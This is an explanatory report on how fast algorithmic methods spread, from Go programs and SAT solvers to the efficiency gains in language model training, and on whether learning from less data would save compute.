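Chess programs traditionally looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Nobody could write a good enough formula for Go, where the value of a stone depends on distant parts of the board. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that instead played many random games from a position and counted how many each side won. It was weak, partly because it used computing time on bad moves as well as good ones.

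In 2006 the French researcher Rémi Coulom combined random games with a growing tree of possible moves, and called the result Monte Carlo tree search. The same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a simple rule for dividing the effort, which chooses the move with the highest value of

wins ÷ tries + c × √(ln(total tries) ÷ tries)

The first part is higher for moves that have done well, and the second is higher for moves the program has hardly tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. Suppose c is 1 and the program has won 60 of 100 tries with move A and 5 of 10 with move B. Move A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and move B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next, in case B's lower win rate was bad luck.

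Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the small-board Go tournament at the Computer Olympiad in spring 2006. By August, MoGo, a program from another French group, led the rankings on a public server where Go programs played each other. By 2008 most of the strongest programs used the method, including Many Faces of Go, a commercial program that had relied on hand-written Go knowledge since the 1980s. The core of the method takes a few pages to describe, and it worked on a home computer. More hardware still helped, and MoGo was running on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer when it beat a professional on a full-size board in 2008 with a nine-stone head start.

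### AlphaZero's successors, 2017–2020

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) that December. A neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who will win. Tree search uses these suggestions to find better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. Each improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

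DeepMind published the method in detail but released neither its code nor the trained network. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, put an open version called Leela Zero online within weeks. Reproducing the training was harder, because DeepMind had used thousands of its own AI chips to generate games for AlphaZero. Pascutto estimated that repeating the AlphaGo Zero run on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to contribute time on their home computers.

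In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook researchers released ELF OpenGo, which won all its test games against leading professionals. Facebook had the hardware to train it on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks. The researchers published both the code and the trained network.

Then the amount of hardware needed fell sharply. By June 2019 David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, had trained a program called KataGo that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. He put the saving at 50-fold, and the hardware figures support him:

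ELF OpenGo: 2,000 chips × 14 days = 28,000 chip-days

KataGo: 30 chips × 19 days = 570 chip-days

28,000 ÷ 570 ≈ 49

At $3 an hour for each chip, roughly what cloud companies charged at the time, the cost fell from about $2 million to about $41,000. The $2 million figure is for Facebook's copy, and DeepMind's own run may have been more or less efficient. Some of the saving came from tricks that apply only to Go, such as training the network to predict who will own each point on the board. Even so, about twenty months after DeepMind's paper, one programmer with an employer's support could do what had taken a large company's computing resources.

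Neural networks reached the leading chess program, Stockfish, by a different route. AlphaZero's large network is slow without a graphics chip or something similar, while Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a small network for shogi that suits this kind of search. Each move changes the place of only one or two pieces, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. The idea took about two years to spread from shogi to chess, although both communities shared code freely, probably partly because Nasu had described it in Japanese. Another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted it for Stockfish, and Stockfish's developers added it to the program in August 2020. Three months later, the developers of Komodo, a commercial rival, released a version with a similar network.

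### The lags compared

In the table, the first independent version is the first program built by another team that could compete with the original or with the best programs in its field. "Common use" means that most leading programs had the method or that outsiders could easily get it, so those dates are approximate.

| Method | First result | First independent version | Replication lag | Common use |
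|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point methods | April 1984 | OB1, autumn 1989 | 5½ years | about 1991 |
| Learning from contradictions in SAT | GRASP, 1996 | relsat, 1997 | about 1 year | 2001–2003 |
| Chaff's faster design | 2001 | Limmat, 2002 | about 1 year | 2003–2005 |
| Monte Carlo tree search in Go | Crazy Stone, spring 2006 | MoGo, August 2006 | a few months | about 2008 |
| Self-play learning in Go | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 7 months | about 2019 |
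| Small neural evaluators, from shogi to chess | 2018 | Stockfish, August 2020 | about 2 years | late 2020 |

### What speeds or slows the spread of a method

A clear published description mattered most in the fastest cases. The teams behind Limmat and Leela Zero, for example, worked without the original code. Karmarkar also published his algorithm but left out the techniques that made it quick, and outsiders took years to work them out. A company can therefore keep a lead for some time by publishing the principle and withholding the engineering. Chaff differed from GRASP mostly in engineering, and that engineering turned a promising research idea into a tool that industry wanted.

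Open code removes the need to rediscover such details. It helps less skilled teams most, because expert teams can often rebuild a program from the paper alone. It also speeds up later improvements. Biere and colleagues trace the 2022 SAT winner to the 2021 winner, which its developers had based on the 2020 winner. Each team started with the best existing program and only had to find the next improvement.

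Developers can use shared tests to check whether their copy of a method works. After the dispute over Karmarkar's claims, researchers put a standard set of linear programs online so that anyone could compare solvers. SAT researchers had agreed on a common file format by 1993, and Go programmers had their public server. Without such tests, a team that has misunderstood a paper may not find out for months.

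An inventor who announces a result reveals that it is possible, and that knowledge can matter even when the details stay secret. Fiacco and McCormick had a suitable method in 1968 but did not pursue it because they expected it to do worse than other methods. After 1984, researchers had a reason to spend years on the same idea. Volunteers would hardly have given Leela Zero so much computing time if DeepMind had not already shown that self-play worked.

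Patents had less effect than AT&T hoped. Its patent drove a small company out of business, but the developers took their work to CPLEX. AT&T told Shanno's group that it welcomed their research and objected only to sales, and IBM had a general agreement that let it use the patent. Patents can even encourage openness. One participant in Saltzman's newsgroup debate, who had talked to people at Bell Laboratories, had little doubt that AT&T would have kept the algorithm secret without patent protection, though others thought it would have published anyway.

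Hardware delayed the spread of AlphaZero's method more than any other method in the table. Pascutto could write the program in weeks, but matching the original's strength took either months of other people's computing time or a company with 2,000 graphics chips. Hardware stopped being an obstacle once somebody found a more efficient way to train.

### How well these cases fit AI

Testing an idea takes much less computing in these fields than at the frontier of AI. A recent SAT competition used 400 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, so a complete test takes at most 2 million seconds, or 23 days on one processor core. A university can spread that over a few dozen cores and finish by the next day. A frontier training run uses roughly 100,000 chips for three months. Small experiments help AI developers too, but the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, and an outsider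 would need a lot of computing to check whether they had copied those methods correctly.

Most SAT researchers and Go programmers also had little reason to stop others from copying their methods. They wanted recognition, which they earned by publishing or winning contests, and nobody worried that a strong Go program could be used to cause mass harm. An AI company with a hundredfold efficiency gain would have a lot of money at stake, and possibly a safety reason to keep the method secret. Karmarkar's case is the closest match, because a large company owned the invention and tried to profit from it. It is also the slowest in the table, so the lags of a year or less in SAT and Go may make copying look easier than it would be in AI.

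Other differences suggest that new AI methods would be copied faster. Only 25 solvers entered the 2002 SAT competition, and interior-point methods depended on a few small groups with little money. Leading AI developers employ far more people and can spend billions of dollars to catch up with a rival. Researchers in the 1980s also exchanged results mainly through journals and conferences, where a paper could take years to appear. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more, and six episodes are too few to settle it.

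The sample probably makes methods seem to spread faster than they usually do, because historians can only describe methods that became known. If a company found a faster solver in 1990, used it internally and never told anyone, the solver would not appear in the table.

A developer has to learn a new AI method, such as AlphaZero's, and then carry out the training. Secrecy and a lack of practical know-how affect only the learning. A developer with 1,000 H100s who had the complete recipe for a hundredfold gain on the first day would still need about three months to train a model that matches Grok 4.

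## How large have the leaps in AI training been, and do they help small developers?

The largest known leap in AI training is the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. It cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 8-fold in very small training runs, and by an estimated 350-fold in runs ten million times larger. Most other tested changes cut compute by half or less. The largest gains grow with the size of the run, so they help rich developers more than poor ones. But they also make it much cheaper to match a model that was recently at the frontier.

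### How fast the compute requirement falls

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year. This is very uncertain, and Epoch gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. These differences compound, so over three years the compute needed falls 27-fold at threefold a year and 1,000-fold at tenfold.

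Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. One is to choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The list usually has only a few models, so one odd pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such cases as real progress. Its own direct comparisons give a central estimate of tenfold a year, but individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold.

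The other way is to fit an equation that relates test scores to compute and release date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, converted to odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds by about 2.2. At equal compute, models from the end of the period had about twice the odds of models from the beginning. Doubling the odds through compute alone takes 7.5 times as much compute, so shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

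Such an equation misleads if its assumptions are wrong. The 2024 study, which found that efficiency improved threefold a year, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that, without this assumption, the estimated rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the study and wrote Epoch AI's review, concedes that the objection may be devastating. Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences between developers and found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

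They also applied the first method to the same data, tracking the smallest model that reached a fixed, low score. The compute that model needed fell 50-fold in about two years among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on whose models are counted.

Agreement between estimates can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the rate at three- or fourfold a year. One is the study that Whitfill criticised, one is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

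Most measurements leave out post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI tried to account for post-training in its tenfold guess, which is one reason the guess exceeds most of the measured rates. As a check, Epoch AI compared GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025. OpenAI trained both with about the same compute, and the newer model's much higher score on a general knowledge test implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

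### How much of this is better data?

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that design changes alone could produce such a gain, because the two models' designs are not that different. One explanation is that most of the progress came from better data.

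Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two models with almost the same design and training set-up, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 is far better on standard tests. He attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which include vast amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. He admits that he is arguing from experience in the field and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

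*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment by Patel and Han, comes close to that test. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, the better data gave a 12-fold gain and the better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. With both changes together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far slower than the usual estimates. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han tested neither post-training nor the artificial text that Millidge considers so important.

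Data improvements may favour small developers. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps small models because their capacity is limited, but larger models have room for that text too, and strict filtering can leave them with too little training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but eventually did harm as compute grew. Anyone can also download the datasets that Patel and Han used, though not the data that leading companies commission from experts.

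### LSTMs against Transformers

The other explanation is that a few improvements in method become more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs. A revised version published in November 2026 changed many of their figures.

They began with ablations, in which a researcher puts one old component back into a modern design and measures how much more compute the model then needs to perform equally well. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most components made little difference:

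- A newer way of marking the position of each word saved a factor of 1.44.
- Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, saved 1.67.
- A change to the step that keeps numbers inside the network within a stable range saved 1.87.
- The schedule for how strongly to adjust the parameters over the run changed the compute by less than 5%.

Efficiency gains from separate improvements do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in published papers therefore overestimates total progress.

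The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of less than 100-fold in small models, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test. To look for the rest of the estimated gain, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each.

To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. The first version of the paper gave these figures as 6.3 and 26. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

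The results from 2017 support a gain of that order. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked up how much training compute the original Transformer and its rivals needed to reach similar translation scores. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP against 7.7 × 10^19 for a rival, and the larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 against 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of roughly 20 to 50 times. They suggest that the gain grows with scale because each word in a Transformer draws directly on every earlier word in the text, which takes extra arithmetic that a small model can't put to much use.

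### The Chinchilla correction

The second large gain came from a better way to divide a budget. Training compute is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × words of training text

The compute needed for training depends on the size of the network and the amount of text, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer with more compute can therefore enlarge the network, use more text, or do both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who named their model Chinchilla, found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute would train a network ten times larger on ten times as much text.

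Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data does little harm near the sizes he tested, but it strays further from the best division as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the equations, not from an experiment, that the rule causes a 3.7-fold loss of efficiency at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Correcting the division cost nothing and required no new design, but developers with small budgets gained little because they had been losing little.

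### The extrapolation and its weaknesses

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023. They did so at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the long-run trend for notable models stood in 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper's exact total is 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold a year, which is about half the total of 6,930-fold in its first version. Under different assumptions, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

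In the first version's figures, a developer whose budget never grows gains far less from algorithmic progress. If training runs follow their historical growth to about 10^23 FLOP in 2025, the gain since 2017 over an LSTM is 21,400-fold, an average of about 3.5-fold a year. For a developer who stays at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought reads the gain from the same paper as 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The revision halved the total for 2023, so the 21,400 is probably too high as well. The paper's text puts the gain at 10^18 FLOP at only about 20-fold, lower than Forethought's reading, but this is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap it reports at a smaller scale.

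Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from adopting the Transformer. A small developer already using Transformers in 2018 gained much less from later advances. The measured gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that if nobody invented anything new and companies just trained ever larger Transformers, efficiency would still appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

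The weakest part of this argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes that a trend continues over a further hundred-thousandfold increase in compute. Grok 4 used about 40,000 times more compute than that 2023 level. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

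Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also left out improvements in post-training and in data, though they used published estimates for data. Either could bring larger gains than anything they measured. Epoch AI points out that models improved a great deal in the year before its 2026 review, while training compute grew little. Better data explain this more easily than a method that needs ever larger runs. The experiments still provide good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range tested, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

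### Two lines on a graph

A scale-dependent improvement is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used, so small developers gain less from it than large ones. The difference shows on a graph with ability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each mark is ten times the one before. The old method is a line that rises to the right. A new method that needs a tenth of the compute at every scale is a parallel line one mark to the left. A scale-dependent method is a steeper line that starts close to the old one and moves further from it as compute increases.

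The table puts invented numbers on the two cases. Each row is a level of ability.

| Old method needs | New method with the same gain at every scale | New method with a gain that grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 (10-fold gain) | 5 × 10^22 (2-fold) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 (10-fold gain) | 10^24 (10-fold) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 (10-fold gain) | 2 × 10^25 (50-fold) |

With the parallel line, everyone's effective compute rises tenfold, whether they have 10^23 FLOP or 10^27. With the steeper line, a developer with 10^23 FLOP gets only about three times as much effective compute, while one with 10^27 gets about 400 times as much, so the small developer falls further behind. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion, warning that new designs could increase inequality between developers.

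However, the last row shows that a scale-dependent leap can also let more developers build a given powerful system. Matching the old frontier model took 10^27 FLOP, or about $1 billion at 2025 prices. It now costs $100 million with the parallel line and $20 million with the steeper, scale-dependent one. A company with $20 million to spend on compute can therefore match the old frontier only in the scale-dependent case, and a university group with $100,000 can't in either case. For a particular dangerous capability, the gain that matters is the one at the scale where that capability appears.

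Released models fit this picture fairly well. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods helped developers far more in reaching a fixed, lower score with small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold, from about 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21, or from roughly $130,000 to $2,500. But this was an easy score on a multiple-choice test, and reaching it cheaply is weak evidence that anyone could cheaply train a model that helps to make weapons.

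Scale dependence also affects how suddenly a gain arrives. The Transformer's advantage grew gradually because nobody in 2017 was training models large enough to get all of it. Forethought observes that the same discovery has a larger effect if it comes when training runs are bigger. If researchers had known only LSTMs until 2026 and then found the Transformer, the companies with the most compute would have gained several hundredfold or more at once. A comparable discovery now would not need years of growth in computing to show its full effect.

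### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sections, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word, so it can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and put the saving in training compute at no more than twofold at any scale. Forethought cites two studies with larger figures, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies the gain grows with compute, but the larger figure comes from the smaller scale, so they disagree on its size. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7- to 11-fold, but the upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

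Reasoning models may be the most recent leap. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and rivals followed with similar models within months. After ordinary training, developers have the model work through problems in writing and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer, so it learns to reason at length before it replies.

In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as GPT-4o, the model that o1 probably started from. Other tests and pairs of models gave multiples between 1 and 100, centred on about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

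Part of this gain moves the cost from training to use, so a small developer who saves on training has to pay more each time the model answers. With extended thinking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per question as without it, and Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of its improvement to this extra thinking. The gain was largest in mathematics and similar subjects, where a computer can check answers, and about a tenth of the tests showed no improvement.

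Nobody has cleanly measured whether the gain from reasoning training grows with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model must solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner. If that is right, small developers gain most from this method when someone else has released a strong open-weight model that they can train further.

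The table shows which of these changes count as algorithmic leaps by converting each gain into the time ordinary progress would have taken to produce it.

| Change | Estimated gain | Time at 3-fold a year | Time at 10-fold a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at 2017 scale | 77 | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Chinchilla, at 2023 scale | 3.7 | 1.2 years | 7 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
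| Mixture-of-experts, low estimate | 2 | 8 months | 4 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Mixture-of-experts, high estimate | 20 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | Forethought |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | Epoch AI |

The Transformer qualifies as a leap at the slower rate of ordinary progress and comes close at the faster one. Reasoning training qualifies only if ordinary progress is slow. Neither was a hundredfold gain when it was discovered. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei describing a similar pattern, in which companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and once in a while tenfold.

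### Who can find the next one?

Past algorithmic improvements took little computing to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Training all the models in the Transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which would cost about $40 at 2025 prices.

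Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have found with limited resources. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter used almost no compute in total because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation, but some of these required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across machines, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

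The true amounts of compute were higher. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work confirming that an idea was still effective in large models. Barnett also had to omit the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything in post-training. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

The compute used to discover each new algorithmic improvement also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If that continues, discovering a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The compute would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices, which is too much for most academics but not for a start-up.

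A small group can look for improvements that work at any scale, but these have been modest. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three methods that they expected to help at every scale gave a combined efficiency gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, so their term for such methods, "compute-independent", may be an overstatement. Two others, which they expected to help only in large models, made the smaller model less efficient and roughly broke even in the larger one. Both models were too small to show whether these two methods would help at larger scales.

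A researcher who can run only small experiments might therefore reject the most valuable ideas. Josephson, who worked on that study, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which gives rich companies an advantage in finding them. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described the opposite problem, saying that many ideas look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones.

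Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubts that researchers need such large experiments. He argues that they can extrapolate from smaller ones, and notes that progress hasn't slowed even though only a few runs a year are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

The Transformer is a difficult case for Josephson's view, because its inventors beat their rivals more than 20-fold with eight chips. But their experiments could not show that the advantage would last through a ten-million-fold increase in compute. A small group could make a similar discovery today and publish it as a useful trick, and a company with thousands of chips might be the first to learn how much it helps at large scale.

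## Would an AI that learns from far less data also need far less compute?

An AI that learns from far less data would not necessarily need far less compute. Most of the data-saving methods that researchers have tested use more compute overall, because they do much more arithmetic on each piece of data. The human brain suggests that better methods are possible, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to copy what the brain does.

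### How large is the gap between people and machines?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over a childhood of 16-hour days this comes to

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much language as a person learns from. But researchers disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

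One objection is that evolution did much of the training before the child was born. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the learning method and the drives that steer it. This is a good reply to the idea that babies inherit a store of knowledge, but a weaker one to the idea that they inherit a few useful assumptions, such as that objects still exist when out of sight. Such assumptions could take up little space and still save a lot of learning.

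The word count also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that these would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well below what a frontier model is trained on. Measured in raw bits, however, the child receives more data than the model. If the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits in 200 million waking seconds. That is about 15 times the 1.6 × 10^14 bits in a collection of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits per token, although much of what people see is repetitive.

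People born blind or deaf are better evidence than either calculation. They miss a large part of this sensory data, yet they are just as intelligent as everyone else. So the volume of sights and sounds probably doesn't explain why people learn so quickly. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This point is less convincing, because a signed conversation carries as much language as a spoken one.

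Prior experience probably matters more. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of moving around in the world. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on such knowledge by disguising objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Language models benefit from experience too. A model trained on trillions of words can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing a single example.

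Even machines that have already had a lot of training learn new skills slowly. Patel points out that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single office skill to models already trained on much of the internet. A model in training may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might work through it once or twice. Patel also calculates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even if the teenager's first 16 years all count as practice. Part of that difference may come from hardware, since the network has to be small enough to run on the car's computer, and small networks need more data. A fair comparison would therefore shrink the million-fold gap a lot, but probably wouldn't close it.

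It is also unclear whether AI is catching up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that nobody knows how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. Models have become much better, but developers have also given them much better data.

### How much data can a larger network save?

Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, AI models may just need to be larger to learn from as little data as people do.

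The formula behind the Chinchilla correction gives a way to check. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to their results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and E are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the penalty for the network's limited size, and it shrinks as the network grows. The last term is the penalty for limited data.

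Suppose a developer starts with the best division of compute between the two. Compute is proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters costs as much as 1% more data. Adding 1% to the parameters cuts the network penalty by 0.34%, and adding 1% to the data cuts the data penalty by 0.28%. At the best division these two savings must be equal, since otherwise the developer could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. This means that

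0.34 × network penalty = 0.28 × data penalty

and the network penalty is 0.28 ÷ 0.34 = 0.82 times the data penalty.

Now give the developer unlimited parameters. The network penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old size without changing the loss. Since that penalty is proportional to 1 ÷ D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large network would therefore need about a ninth of the data. The brain has 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters, and a network 20 times larger would need between a fifth and a quarter of the data.

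The same equation shows what these savings cost in compute. Each row of the table keeps the loss the same.

| Reduction in data | Increase in parameters | Change in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.2 times as much |
| 4-fold | 12-fold | 3.1 times as much |
| 8-fold | 12,000-fold | 1,500 times as much |

Halving the training data adds little to the cost of training a model, but further cuts raise the cost steeply. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, cutting the data to an eighth would raise the cost to about $1.5 trillion.

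If the equation holds, developers can't reach human sample efficiency by making today's models larger. Patel makes this argument with a rounder figure of tenfold and concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". His conclusion is about data, and it doesn't settle how much compute a different training method would need, because the equation describes only one family of methods.

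The ninefold limit doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reanalysed the original results and found errors in the fitted equation. The corrected version supports the rule that networks and data should grow about equally, which means the two exponents are nearly the same. If both are 0.35, the limit becomes 2^(1 ÷ 0.35), or about sevenfold.

A more serious problem is that the equation adds the two penalties together. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the effects of network size and data depend on each other. On one collection of training runs, it roughly halved the prediction error within the tested range. Far outside that range it had little advantage, and a variant of the older formula did better. The ninefold limit is a rough guide because it assumes an infinitely large network, which is as far outside the tested range as possible.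 The equation also assumes that the model reads each text only once, but there are several ways to get more out of the same text.

### How do existing methods save data?

The simplest way to use less data is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text improve a model almost as much as the same amount of fresh text. Four passes over 1 trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass over 4 trillion, so the developer needs only a quarter as much text but saves no compute.

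Further passes over the same text help less and eventually make the model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They think developers will soon be in roughly this position, because the supply of web text grows about 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. When they trained on 200 million tokens, both too many passes and too large a network made the model worse, because it began to memorise its training text instead of learning general patterns.

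Kim and colleagues found two remedies. One was a much stronger version of a standard penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, about 30 times the usual strength for the largest networks. The other was an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately whose predictions are averaged. Each network starts from different random numbers, so it learns somewhat different things from the same text. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that ever more and ever larger networks would raise this to 5.17 times.

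The compute bill is enormous. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which for 200 million tokens means a network of 10 million parameters. One pass over the text then takes

6 × 10 million × 200 million = 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP

One pass with all five of the larger networks takes 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 700 times the small network's compute. Each larger network made at least eight passes, so the ensemble used more than 5,000 times as much compute as the small network. The ensemble was also a much better model, so some of that compute went toward improving its ability as well as reducing the text it needed.

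Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight networks into a single network that takes less compute to run and keeps 83% of the improvement. But a developer still has to train the eight networks first, and distillation adds to the compute needed to build the model.

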